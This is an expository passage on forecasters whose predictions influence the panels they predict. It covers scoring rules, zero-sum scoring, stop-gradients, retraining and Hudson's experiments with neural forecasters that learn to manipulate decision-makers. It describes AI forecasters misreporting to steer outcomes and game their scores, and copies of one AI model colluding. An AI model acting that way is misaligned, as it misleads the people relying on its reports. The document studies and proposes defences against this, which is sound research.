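A forecaster that shared the organiser's goal would have no reason to recommend the worse draft. In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result for a principal who always follows the recommendation. They prove that the workable payment schemes amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's success.

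Suppose the organiser wants endorsement and sells shares that pay one point each if the panel endorses. The price per share rises steadily from 0 to 1 point as the forecaster buys up to one share. A forecaster that expects endorsement with probability 0.5 buys until the price reaches 0.5. It then holds half a share, which is worth 0.25 points on average and cost 0.125, so its expected profit is 0.125. With the second draft it would stop at a quarter of a share and expect a profit of only about 0.031. It therefore recommends the first draft, and the number of shares it buys reveals its forecast. This scheme is equivalent to paying half the Brier score plus half a point for endorsement. The bonus is large enough to outweigh anything the forecaster could gain from a more predictable verdict.

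Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that such a scheme can strictly reward the expert for revealing the best action and its expected value to the principal, but not for revealing any other detail about the outcome. For a yes-or-no verdict, the expected value is the probability of a yes, so no information is lost. If the panel may also stay undecided and the organiser cares only about endorsement, the scheme can't strictly reward the forecaster for separating rejection from indecision. Any such reward would sometimes lead the forecaster to recommend a slightly worse draft because its failures were easier to classify.

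Boeken and colleagues find a way around this limit when the organiser knows that the options differ by some minimum amount. Their Theorem 3 covers the basic scheme, in which the forecaster receives the organiser's utility, meaning the value that the organiser places on the result. If the target is forecast-invariant, an honest list earns the highest expected payment, but so does any other list that leads to the same choice. A forecaster could report 0.9 and 0.1 for the two drafts without losing anything. Theorem 4 adds a small accuracy score to break the tie. Suppose the organiser knows that the two drafts' probabilities of endorsement differ by more than 0.2, and pays

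1 point for endorsement + 0.2 × (1 − (p − y)²)

where p is the forecast for the chosen draft. Honesty earns 0.65 on average. Reporting 0.9 for the first draft loses 0.032 of that, and steering the panel to the second draft leaves at most 0.4125. The accuracy score can't make the worse draft attractive, because its whole range is smaller than the difference in value between the drafts.

All these schemes require the organiser to know what it wants and to write it down as a payment for each outcome. For a forecast of reflective endorsement this is a serious objection. An organiser who pays for endorsement gives the forecaster a reason to get the most persuasive number published. At slope 0.3 that number is 1, which raises the probability of endorsement to 0.72. Nor can the organiser pay for an accurate number in this way. For any given text, the expected payment is a straight line in the probability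 of endorsement, and a straight line can't peak at an intermediate value such as 0.6. (The divergence score avoids this by using the verdicts of at least two panels.)

Hudson adds that the outcome may change what the decision-maker values, or their ability to report it honestly. To reward whatever people would value on reflection, the organiser would already need to know what the forecast is supposed to reveal.

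### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson's own remedy is to ask at least two forecasters for the same list and pay each its score minus the average score of its rivals. The payments always add up to zero, so this is called zero-sum scoring. It needs only one panel and no payment for a particular verdict, and its basic form needs no lottery.

Suppose one forecaster calls 0.7 accurate and an honest rival gives 0.63 for the same text. If the organiser publishes 0.7, the first has an expected Brier score of −0.2380 and the rival −0.2331. After the subtraction, the first forecaster loses 0.0049 points and the rival gains them. Had both been honest, each would have received zero. The false 0.7, which raised a lone forecaster's score by 0.0020, now lowers it by 0.0049, because both forecasters benefit equally from a more predictable panel and the benefit cancels out. With two forecasters and the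 Brier score, the expected payment is

(rival's error)² − (own error)²

If both forecasters told the same lie, the subtraction would leave both with zero, so the organiser also needs a decision rule that gives one of them a reason to report something else. Hudson's Theorem 2 uses a rule called optimistic-max, under which the organiser considers only the most favourable forecast for each option and chooses the option for which that forecast is best. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no forecaster can gain by changing its own report while the others keep theirs. The theorem shows that in every equilibrium under this rule, the organiser chooses the truly best option and every forecaster reports the truth about it.

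The proof begins with a lemma that every forecaster's expected payment in equilibrium is zero. With two forecasters, each can guarantee itself zero by copying the other's whole list, so neither expects less than zero in equilibrium. Since their payments add up to zero, both must expect exactly zero.

Suppose the two drafts have true probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and a forecaster reports 0.7 for the second, so the organiser chooses it. The rival can report 0.25 for that draft without changing the choice, because the organiser ignores the lower number. The rival then expects to gain 0.45², or about 0.20 points. Since the lemma rules out a positive payment in equilibrium, no equilibrium contains a forecast above 0.5 for either draft.

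Suppose instead that a forecaster understates the forecast for the first draft, reporting 0.2. The rival can report 0.5. No forecast on either list is higher, so the organiser chooses the first draft, and the rival expects to gain 0.3², or 0.09 points. This again contradicts the lemma. The only remaining possibility is that the forecaster honestly reports 0.5 for the first draft, and the organiser chooses that draft.

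Forecasts for the rejected draft are less reliable. Under the Brier score, a forecaster could report 0 for the second draft in equilibrium. To expose the error, the rival would have to get that draft chosen by forecasting more than 0.5 for it, and the rival's own error would then be slightly larger than the one it exposed. Under the logarithmic score, exposing the false 0 would be worthwhile, because the forecaster that reported it would have an expected score of −∞. An organiser who also wants to know how the panel would vote with no forecast can't trust the prediction for that case unless some panels actually receive no forecast. Hudson shows that this is easier with competing forecasters than with a single one, because the organiser needs to randomise only among options that it would be willing to use.

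### Other ways of choosing

Optimistic-max ignores half the information when two forecasters disagree, and it favours whichever option someone has overestimated most. Hudson proves that averaging the forecasts also works with two forecasters if the organiser's preferences satisfy a mild consistency condition. With more forecasters, averaging can lead to a choice that no single forecaster can change. Suppose six forecasters all report 0 for the first draft and 0.25 for the second. Even if one of them switches to 1 for the first and 0 for the second, the averages are only 0.17 and 0.21, so the second draft still has the higher average. The theorem holds for larger groups if several forecasters can change their reports together.

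Under another of Hudson's rules, the organiser chooses an option on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one, and otherwise chooses the best option. The only equilibrium is then for forecasters to report honestly on every option. But a disagreement as small as a rounding error would determine the choice, so the panel could receive a draft that nobody thinks is good.

Hudson gives a search that saves the organiser from comparing every text separately. The organiser splits the options in half, asks what would follow from continuing within each half, keeps the better half and repeats. For the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100, this takes about seven comparisons.

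According to Hudson's Theorem 6, zero-sum scoring is the only kind that achieves this result among rules that treat all actions, all outcomes and all forecasters alike. Paying for endorsement isn't a counterexample, because it treats the two verdicts differently. Read literally, the theorem is slightly too strong, because the organiser could add a tiny bonus to both payments for some absurd pair of lists that no equilibrium contains, and the incentives would still work. But its practical lesson is sound. An organiser who hires several forecasters and pays each for its own accuracy leaves each with the original motive to make the panel predictable, so the organiser has to introduce the subtraction deliberately.

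### Shared knowledge, equilibrium and collusion

The theorems assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. If they don't, the payment formula gives the better-informed forecaster an incentive to steer the panel towards the option its rival understands least.

Suppose that one forecaster knows both drafts' probabilities, while its rival knows nothing and reports 0.5 for each. The organiser averages their forecasts. If the informed forecaster is honest, the averages are 0.5 and 0.375, the panel gets the first draft, and both forecasters receive zero because the rival's guess for that draft is correct. If the informed forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the first draft, its average falls to 0.35, the panel gets the second draft, and the informed forecaster gains 0.0625 points at its rival's expense. Othman and Sandholm's lie again raises the forecaster's score, by exactly as much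 as it did without a rival.

Chen and colleagues describe the same motive in their example of the two developers. In their market, each expert's reward is the amount by which it improves on the previous forecast. An expert who can correct the forecast for one developer but has nothing to add about the other will want the manager to hire the first, and so may disparage the second. Hudson names differing information as the main theoretical gap in the zero-sum scheme, and has tested the scheme only in a small simulation.

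Equilibrium is also a strong assumption for forecasters that learn from their payments. If both report 0.2 for the first draft and 0.25 for the second, the panel always gets the second, both receive zero, and no verdict ever reveals their error about the first. To correct it, one of them must already know that the first draft would do better and that saying so would change the organiser's choice. Learning is easier when the false report is about the draft the panel reads, because the same verdict scores both forecasters and much of the luck cancels out of the difference between their scores. Even so, it would take about 760 panels for the loss of 0.0049 points from the false report of 0.7 to reach two standard errors.

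Forecasters that care only about their payments have little to gain from colluding. Their payments always sum to zero, and a single honest forecaster with the same knowledge is enough to make any coalition that misreports the chosen option lose money overall. The danger arises when forecasters share an outside motive. Suppose two forecasters both want the panel to endorse, and both say that 1 is the accurate number. The panel reads 1 and endorses with probability 0.72, and each forecaster receives zero, the same as if both had been honest. A single forecaster paid by the Brier score would have lost 0.04 points by getting 1 published. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers one expert with a personal interest in the decision, and designs scoring rules that make honesty the expert's best choice despite that interest. To use such rules, the organiser needs to know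 something about what the expert stands to gain.

Either colluder could gain about 0.08 points by betraying the other and reporting 0.72, and this temptation is the main protection against collusion. The protection is weakest between two copies of the same AI model, which may have the same outside motive and expect each other to reason alike. But using copies is the easiest way to satisfy the assumption that both forecasters know the same things. Two models from different developers would find it harder to coordinate, but they would know different things, so each could gain by steering the panel towards whatever the other understood least.

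## Training methods that do not reward influence, and tests in simulation

The developer of an AI forecaster chooses both the scoring rule and how the scores change the system, whereas an organiser who hires a human forecaster can change only the payment. The developer could therefore keep the ordinary Brier score and still train the forecaster without rewarding it for a report's effect on the panel. Several methods do this by comparing possible reports while holding fixed the probability of endorsement that the last report produced.

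### Holding the outcome fixed

When a forecaster raises its report slightly, its expected score changes partly through accuracy and partly through influence on the panel. For the Brier score, the accuracy term is 2(f(p) − p) and the influence term is f′(p)(2p − 1). At a slope of 0.3 and a report of 0.675, these are −0.105 and +0.105, which cancel, so a forecaster that maximises its score stays at 0.675. If the developer removes the influence term, the report falls to 0.6, where the accuracy term is zero.

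Developers can remove the term with a stop-gradient, an instruction that makes the training software treat a number as a constant when it works out how to adjust the model. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study forecasters that have a stop-gradient on f(p). These forecasters can settle only on a forecast that Perdomo and colleagues call stable, meaning that no other report would score better if the probability stayed at the value that forecast produced. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, where f(p) = p. At a fixed point, p already has the best expected score. If f(p) differs from p, reporting f(p) would score higher, so p isn't stable.

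The rule has to be strictly proper for this to work. Suppose the forecaster receives p if the panel endorses and 1 − p if it rejects. With the outcome held fixed, the best report is 1 whenever endorsement is more likely than rejection, and 0 whenever it is less likely. A panel with a slope of 0.3 endorses with probability 0.72 after reading a report of 1, so that report is stable even though it is wrong by 0.28. A report of 0 is also stable, because the panel then endorses with probability 0.42.

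Treutlein and Hudson also describe the process as a game between two parts of one AI system. The first part writes the forecast that scores best given the system's current belief about the panel, and the second updates the belief to match the forecast. The game is in equilibrium only at a fixed point. But if the first part takes the second part's update into account, it chooses 0.675. Both versions have equally accurate information about the response function, so a forecaster can understand its influence perfectly and still not use it.

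A stable forecast usually has a worse score than the score-maximising one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable solutions can be far from optimal in terms of loss after deployment, and they develop algorithms that minimise this loss directly. At a slope of 0.6, the stable forecast of 0.6 has an expected Brier score of −0.24, while a forecast of 1 has −0.16. This difference does not harm someone who wants to know what the panel will conclude, but a developer who ranks forecasters by Brier score would think the stop-gradient had made the forecaster worse.

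### Repeated retraining

Many organisations already do something similar to a stop-gradient when they retrain a model on new data. The forecaster publishes a number, the developer observes how panels respond, and the next version reports the probability that best fits those responses. For the panel, each new forecast is f applied to the previous one. At a slope of 0.3, each round reduces the forecast's distance from 0.6 by 70%, so a forecaster that starts at 0.9 next reports 0.69, then 0.627, then 0.608.

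In general, each round of retraining multiplies the distance by the slope, so retraining converges if the slope is between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove a version of this result for machine-learning models (Theorem 3.5). The data must respond weakly enough to the model, and the threshold depends on the shape of the loss function. For the Brier score, the threshold is a slope of 1.

Smaller adjustments help when a panel reacts strongly against forecasts. At a slope of −1.5, each full retraining moves the report further from 0.6. Suppose instead that the forecaster moves only a fifth of the way from its last report to the panel's response. After a report of 0.62, the panel endorses with probability 0.57, so the next report is 0.61, and the one after that is 0.605. Treutlein and Hudson prove that small enough gradient steps starting near a fixed point converge to it if the slope there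 is below 1, however negative it is. If the response jumps over the diagonal, there is no fixed point, so no step size can help. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, full retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

If the panel has several fixed points, the starting point determines which one the forecaster reaches. The last two columns of the table use the panel for which forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate.

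| Rounds of retraining | Slope 0.3, starting at 0.9 | Three fixed points, starting at 0.61 | Three fixed points, starting at 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.610 | 0.590 |
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.612 | 0.588 |
| 2 | 0.627 | 0.615 | 0.585 |
| 5 | 0.601 | 0.627 | 0.572 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.670 | 0.519 |
| 20 | 0.600 | 0.858 | 0.135 |

The forecaster moves away from the middle fixed point because the slope there is 1.225, so each round enlarges any small error by more than a fifth. This panel would endorse with probability 0.6 if it saw no forecast. A developer who began with records of panels that had seen no forecast would therefore start slightly above or below 0.6, depending on sampling error. Even with 2,400 past panels, the standard error of the estimate is 0.01. The forecaster no longer chooses a verdict to improve its score, but after enough rounds it still brings about near-certain endorsement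 or near-certain rejection. Treutlein and Hudson therefore recommend such forecasters only where there is a single safe fixed point or where a randomly chosen one is likely to be safe.

Retraining on live panels also requires many panels. A developer needs more than 500 to measure, with a standard error of 0.02, the response to the first forecast of 0.69, and as many again for the next round. A forecaster that already has a good model of the panel could calculate the same rounds itself before publishing anything.

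Conditional forecasts avoid repeated retraining. Boeken and colleagues prove (Theorem 6) that one round of fitting gives the correct forecast for each text if the forecasts affect only which text the panel reads and every text has some chance of being shown. The panel never sees these forecasts, so retraining on new data would give the same ones.

### Learning from one verdict at a time

A developer can also adjust the forecaster after every verdict. Under the Brier score, a gradient step moves the report slightly towards 1 if the panel endorsed and towards 0 if it rejected. The training software receives the verdict as a plain number, with no record of how the report affected it, so the update has a stop-gradient by default. Treutlein and Hudson also analyse a "backwards-facing oracle", proposed by Stuart Armstrong in 2018, which trains on its average loss over all past outcomes. They prove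 that if its forecasts converge, the limit is a fixed point.

Other training methods use the same verdicts but reward influence. In policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model samples different reports and the developer makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. At a slope of 0.3, reports near 0.675 score highest on average, so training moves the model's reports towards that value. Treutlein and Hudson note that the same happens if the model learns a table of the average score for each possible report and picks the report with the highest.

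GRPO, the algorithm behind much of the recent work on language-model forecasters, is a policy-gradient method. It is harmless on past events, because the outcome is the same for every sampled report. With live panels, its effect would depend on how the developer collected the verdicts. If each sampled report went to its own panel, the training would reward influence. If the developer published one of the sampled reports and scored the whole group against the single verdict that followed, the reward for influence would almost disappear. A more predictable panel would then raise every score in the group by nearly the same amount, and GRPO subtracts the group's average. (This assumes that the reports are close together and that the developer leaves out the division by the spread of rewards.)

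### Regret and markets

Researchers often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the difference between its total score and the score of the best alternative. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. Treutlein and Hudson compare the forecaster with an expert who is scored on the verdicts that the forecaster's own reports produced. The best such expert knows each probability f(p) and reports it, so under the Brier score the forecaster's expected regret in each round is (p − f(p))². They prove in Theorem 12 that, under mild conditions, a forecaster has no regret exactly when its average error shrinks to zero.

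At a slope of 0.3, a forecaster that always reports 0.675 has a regret of about 0.0028 per panel, or 2.8 points after a thousand panels, while one that always reports 0.6 has none. Some work on performative prediction instead defines regret by what each report would have scored after changing the panel. Under that definition, 0.675 has no regret and 0.6 has a regret of 0.00225 per panel. A developer who uses a "no-regret" algorithm therefore needs to know which definition its guarantee uses.

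Markets can also reduce the reward for influence, by dividing it among many traders. In Treutlein and Hudson's model, every trader submits a probability, the panel reads the average weighted by each trader's capital, and a proper scoring rule pays each trader for its own report. Let w be a trader's share of the capital and p̄ the market's forecast. The trader's best report p, if it is strictly between 0 and 1, satisfies

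p − f(p̄) = w · f′(p̄) · g(p)/g′(p)

This is the same balance that a single forecaster faces, except that the influence is multiplied by w. With n equal traders, the Brier score and a slope of 0.3, the market's forecast exceeds the fixed point of 0.6 by 0.03/(0.7n − 0.3). The forecast is the usual 0.675 with one trader, 0.627 with two, 0.604 with ten and 0.6004 with a hundred.

The result can fail when one trader holds much of the capital. Suppose one trader holds half and many tiny traders hold the rest. At the same slope, the large trader reports about 0.622, the market forecast is 0.613, and the panel endorses with probability 0.604. The tiny traders all report 0.604, so they are more accurate than the market. But if the organiser published their average instead, they would gain influence. The model also assumes that all traders know the response function and report once, at the same time.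 Traders with private information or a shared plan could behave differently.

### Influence that training still rewards

Holding the outcome fixed changes what one training step rewards. Hudson lists four ways a forecaster could become manipulative even though no gradient passes through its effect on the world.

The trained model might itself search over several reports, predict the score each would bring, and give the one with the highest predicted score. A developer might build this search deliberately, or it might emerge from training. A stop-gradient affects how training adjusts the model's weights, but it doesn't control how the finished model compares reports.

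Selection can also reward influence. A developer might train several forecasters and keep the one with the best record, or customers might choose among competing companies by their records. A forecaster's record includes any points it gained by making panels predictable. As with trial and error, this pressure is strong only if the panel responds strongly to forecasts, because otherwise the advantage is too small to show up in a realistic number of panels.

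The third method is to train on historical data and rely on how the model generalises. A model that reports what it believes and a model that reports whatever will score best give identical answers about past events, so their training scores can't distinguish them. Their answers differ only when a forecast can change the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson think a model trained on history may never learn to influence outcomes, because doing so gains nothing during training. Hudson considers such training a risk, because after deployment the model may know that its forecasts now have effects. Neither argument establishes which habit a particular model will learn. A developer could learn more by describing to the model a panel with a slope of 0.6 that will read its forecast, and checking whether the model reports 0.6 or 1.

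Finally, developers may build powerful forecasters by some process other than gradient-based training. None of the guarantees about stop-gradients would then apply.

### Early experiments on selection

The evidence for the selection route includes small experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). A learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and lost points for squared error. Predicting zero for both was best in any single round, but predicting above 0.5 for the second number made the first number exactly zero in the next round. A learner could therefore accept a greater loss in one round to make the next round easier.

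Ordinary gradient training almost never exploited this. Population-based training runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. When this was added, large populations often began to make predictions above 0.5, although the loss function had not changed. This happened more often in larger populations and with more frequent replacement.

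A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting raised the current reward by half a point and lowered the next one by a full point. The learner's objective counted only the current reward, so it should always have defected. Population-based training again led many learners to cooperate. Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each move, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even without selection among learners. In those runs the learner usually repeated its last move, so cooperating coincided with the high rewards that earlier cooperation had brought.

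Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicted which articles users would click. Each recommendation changed users' interests and their likelihood of returning. In 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way caused larger changes than equally accurate ones that were not. The weakest recommenders showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that a system must predict fairly well before it can benefit from influencing users.

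These learners were tiny compared with a language model, and the researchers built the opportunity for influence into every environment. The experiments show that selection can reward something that the training step ignores, but they can't show how often this happens in large systems. Influence also took effect after a delay in these tests. A panel responds to the forecast before it votes, so its response affects the score that the forecast earns, and selection by score would reward that influence immediately.

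### Taking a forecaster's influence out of its score

Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy they call context swapping. They rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the next learner benefited from any influence. In the first two tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although in small populations with very frequent replacement the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation.

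An organiser could do something similar with two forecasters and two panels, by showing each panel one forecaster's report and scoring the other forecaster on the verdict. Neither forecaster could then improve its own score by influencing a panel. At a slope of 0.3, each would score best by predicting the panel's response to the other's report, and both do so only when each reports 0.6. But the forecasters must be different models. If they were copies of one model and the developer kept whichever model had the highest total score, selection would again favour a model that reports 0.675 for both panels.

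In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rorke suggested scoring only forecasts that nobody has read. For example, an organiser could withhold a random tenth of the forecasts, publish the rest, and score the forecaster only on the verdicts of panels that saw no forecast. The forecaster would then report the probability that an uninfluenced panel endorses. This removes the reward for influence even if the forecaster searches for the highest score or the developer selects by score, provided the selection ignores the record for published forecasts. For the panel with accurate forecasts at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, this method also picks out 0.6, which retraining would almost certainly miss. But the published forecasts could be inaccurate if seeing any forecast at all changes a panel's discussion. The organiser also can't use nine-tenths of the verdicts for training.

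### Errors in randomly generated cases

Oesterheld and colleagues used simulations to estimate how inaccurate a score-maximising forecaster would be in typical cases. They began with yes-or-no questions and linear responses with slopes from 0 to 1. For slopes up to one half, the largest errors they found matched their theoretical bounds. At steeper slopes the errors shrank, as they did for the panel.

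They then generated 1,000 random response functions for questions with five possible outcomes. For each outcome, they randomly drew the five probabilities that would result if the forecast called that outcome certain. The response to any other forecast was an average of these five responses, weighted by the forecast's probabilities. For each function, the researchers searched for the report with the highest Brier score and compared it with the true probabilities and the fixed point. They stopped 52 searches after 120 seconds, which left 948 cases.

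| Straight-line distance | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the report to the true probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| From the report to the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

Overstating one option by seven percentage points and understating another by seven gives a distance of about 0.100. The yes-or-no panel with slope 0.3 has a distance of 0.074 on this scale. The theoretical bounds were much looser than in the yes-or-no case, exceeding the actual error by 0.40 on average. A bound that also used the report, and so could be calculated only once the report had been made, exceeded the actual error by 0.06.

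The average depends heavily on how the researchers generated the cases. Their fitted lines imply an average response strength of about 0.56, measured in the direction where the response was strongest. An audience that mostly ignored forecasts would produce much smaller errors. The response was also random in direction, so calling an option more likely lowered its probability as often as it raised it, whereas real panels might usually follow forecasts or usually resist them. The strength of the response explained only part of the variation in error (correlation 0.31), and the position of the fixed point mattered more.

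### Training forecasters to manipulate, and to stop

We can tell from the random cases which report would score best, but no forecaster had to learn it. Hudson trained neural networks to forecast in a simulated environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables that described the situation. A separate, randomly generated network set the true probability of each outcome after each action. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences received the forecasts for all eight actions and usually chose an action that looked good. Hudson trained the forecasters on the logarithmic score and included their effect on the decision in the gradient, so that training would reward manipulation.

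The first experiment compared this training with two forms of zero-sum scoring, in which a forecaster's reward is its own score minus its rival's. In the form Hudson calls exact, the rival was a frozen copy whose forecast always matched the forecaster's. In the other, the two forecasts came from one network with different parts switched off at random, so they usually differed a little.

Without zero-sum scoring, the forecaster's accuracy improved most on the actions that the decision-maker took. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose and then fell sharply, and from that point the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Hudson explains that this decline reinforces itself, because once the forecast for an action is poor, the forecaster benefits from keeping the decision-maker away from that action, and training then discourages any correction that would make it more attractive. With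 either form of zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept rising.

In the second experiment, Hudson started with forecasters that had already learned to manipulate and tried to train them to stop. One method was to remove the gradient through the decision, as a stop-gradient does. Exact zero-sum scoring had almost the same effect, as expected mathematically, because when a forecaster and its frozen rival make the same forecast, any change in the decision alters both scores equally, leaving only the accuracy term. Zero-sum scoring with two differing forecasts worked faster and ended with greater accuracy and better decisions. Hudson suggests that it led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions.

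The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, more than two forecasters, a different decision rule or forecasters first trained on historical data. The last check suggests that training on historical data gives little protection if later training rewards influence, but it doesn't test whether a model trained only on such data would begin to manipulate after deployment. The experiment's setup also favoured zero-sum scoring, because both forecasts came from the same network and relied on nearly the same knowledge.

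Boeken and colleagues confirmed their corrected estimate of the squared error in a simulation, but they did not train a forecaster in it. They also tested dividing each score by the probability of the action, which was biased in small samples when they had to estimate that probability from the same data. A forecaster that had to learn from such noisy scores would face a harder problem than the one they simulated.

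### What a known response leaves out

In all these simulations, the researchers chose how the audience would respond. This let them compare training methods under the same conditions, but not learn how strongly people follow forecasts. The choice of method matters more when people follow forecasts more strongly: the error in the score-maximising forecast for the panel is more than ten times as large at a slope of 0.4 as at 0.1. An organiser who doesn't know which slope is closer to the truth can't tell from a simulation whether an ordinary Brier-trained forecaster would be good enough.

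A single response function also leaves out much of what people might react to. Members could respond differently to a forecast of 0.7 from a government department and the same forecast from an opponent of the proposal, or to a forecast given with reasons. The same forecast might encourage the proposal's supporters and provoke its opponents, and discussion, which the simulations do not include, could strengthen one of these effects and weaken the other.

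People's response to a forecast might also change as they gain experience with the forecaster. Perdomo and colleagues assume that publishing the same model has the same effect at any time. Suppose the first forecast is 0.9, only 69% of panels endorse the proposal, and newspapers report the gap. The next panels may trust the forecaster less. If their fixed point is still 0.6 and they only respond less strongly to the forecast, retraining reaches 0.6 sooner. If the publicity makes them suspicious of the proposal itself, the fixed point moves, and the forecaster has to learn again from panels that no longer resemble the earlier ones.

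## Should people who are deliberating defer to the forecast?

Panel members who move towards a forecast may be making a mistake or responding sensibly to information, depending first on what they use the forecast for. A member may want to know how the panel will vote, or whether the proposal deserves endorsement. An accurate forecast of 0.9 means that endorsement is likely, even if only because the other members have read the forecast and will follow it. But the forecast is evidence about the proposal's merits only if those merits influenced the number.

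### The Reflection principle

The best-known argument for deferring to one's own later judgment rests on the Reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in "Belief and the Will" (1984). Write Cr₀(A) for a person's present degree of belief, or credence, in a claim A, and Cr₁(A) for the same person's credence at a later time. The principle is

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Under Reflection, your credence in A should be r on the supposition that you will later believe A to degree r. Your present credence should therefore equal the average of the credences you might later hold, weighted by how likely you think each one is. If a member is sure that a day of evidence will leave her 80% confident that the proposal would cut hospital waiting times, Reflection requires her to be 80% confident now.

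Van Fraassen supported the principle with a Dutch book argument, which shows that someone who breaks a rule would accept a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. Briggs sets out the bets in *Distorted Reflection* (2009). Suppose the member thinks there is an even chance that the discussion will leave her 90% confident in the claim about waiting times, but that the claim would then be only 60% likely to be true. She will sell a bookmaker, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, with the sale cancelled unless she becomes 90% confident. If she does, she will buy the ticket back for 90 cents, and the bookmaker makes 30 cents. The bookmaker also bets her 15 cents at even odds that she won't reach 90%, and so makes 15 cents whatever happens.

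Briggs discusses a case from the philosopher Luc Bovens that closely resembles a forecast of deliberation. A scientist at a small-town university believes she has made a great discovery, but she knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. The objection to Reflection assumes that she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives, because expecting evidence is different from having it. Briggs disagrees, arguing that if the scientist expects the new evidence to be true and expects to weigh it properly, she should doubt the hypothesis now. A supporter of the proposal is in the same position if they learn that similar panels usually turned against similar proposals after hearing the evidence.

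### When the later belief is distorted

David Christensen gave the standard counterexample to the Reflection principle in 1991. A drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Under Reflection, someone who is certain she will take it this evening, and so will have that confidence tonight, should have it already. Van Fraassen (1995) compared the critics' cases to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would impair his judgment, and offered a new argument for the principle that did not rely on Dutch books. Spohn (2023) describes it as well known that the principle holds only under restrictions.

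Briggs gives an exact restriction. Reflection binds people who are certain of two things: that their new evidence will be true, and that they will respond to it by conditionalization, which means adopting the credence that their earlier views already assigned to the claim given that evidence. Hardly anyone can be certain of both, so Briggs adds a formula for everyone else:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

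Here D is the amount by which you expect r to exceed the credence that your evidence will support. Briggs applies the formula to Persi, a magician who can convince you that he knows how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, and if he doesn't, his guess has a 50% chance of being right. If he reports heads, you will become certain of heads, but given your current credences, the probability is only 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95, so D is 0.05. A forecast that comes with a persuasive explanation could likewise leave panel members more confident than the forecaster's knowledge justifies.

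According to Briggs, the Dutch book argument doesn't overturn this. A bookmaker can exploit someone who doubts her own future judgment, but the bets expose self-doubt rather than a contradiction among her beliefs. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that, without dubious assumptions of infallibility, a person who conditionalizes can violate Reflection without facing a sure loss.

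A person can reasonably defer to a later belief even if it may be mistaken. Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on reflection*, defend the Reflection principle using an imaginary "Rational Joe", who sometimes overrates his evidence and sometimes underrates it, but expects these errors to balance. Joe can follow the principle although he knows he is fallible. A panel could likewise defer to a forecaster with random errors, but not to one that exaggerates in a predictable direction.

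Deliberation itself may also distort people's judgment. Briggs imagines a university where all the professors think that people may choose what to believe, and a prospective student who expects studying there to leave her 90% confident that God exists. Whether this gives her a reason to believe now depends on whether she regards the course as an education, a threat to her standards, or a mixture of the two. Panel members can ask the same about their deliberation. A prediction that they will endorse the proposal counts in its favour if they expect better evidence to persuade them, but not if they expect to give in to a confident majority.

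### What a panel can learn from the number

Suppose a member thinks the proposal has a probability of 0.5 of cutting waiting times. She also thinks a panel that never sees a forecast would endorse the proposal with probability 0.8 if it would cut waiting times and 0.4 if it would not. Her overall probability that such a panel would endorse it is therefore 0.6, the figure in the running example. If she learns that a well-informed forecaster also gives a probability of 0.6, she learns nothing about waiting times, because she expected that figure already.

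If the forecast is instead 0.7, and the forecaster's extra evidence concerns only waiting times, she can work out that the forecaster gives the claim a probability of 0.75, since 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. She then has good reason to raise her credence from 0.5 to 0.75.

That reason is weaker if the forecaster may have based the 0.7 on how members were recruited. The forecaster might know nothing more about hospitals, but know that the organisers recruited mostly people who already liked the proposal. If the member thinks there is a 40% chance that this explains the 0.7, her credence should be 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65. If she ignored this possibility, her credence would be 0.75, which is 0.10 too high. This excess corresponds to D in Briggs's formula.

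A panel member must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the forecast rests on a study that the panel will discuss on its second day, she should rely on the study instead of the forecast once she understands it. The forecast would still be useful if members had too little time to work through the study and the forecaster could predict what they would conclude with more time.

A positive slope therefore doesn't prove that a panel is reasoning badly. A forecast of 0.7 conveys some of the forecaster's evidence, so members who read it may endorse more often than a panel that never saw it. But they respond to the number whether or not evidence supports it, so even sensible deference lets a forecaster influence the panel and improve their expected score by misreporting.

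For the panel with accurate forecasts at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, a forecaster that knows the panel's response function can report 0.9 and be right without knowing anything about hospitals. It could also have reported 0.1 and been right. A report is evidence for a claim only if the report is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. This forecaster would have reported 0.9 whether or not the claim about waiting times was true, so the member's credence in that claim should stay at 0.5. If the panel then endorses the proposal, she should not take the endorsement as evidence that the forecaster understood the proposal, because the panel was responding to the forecast.

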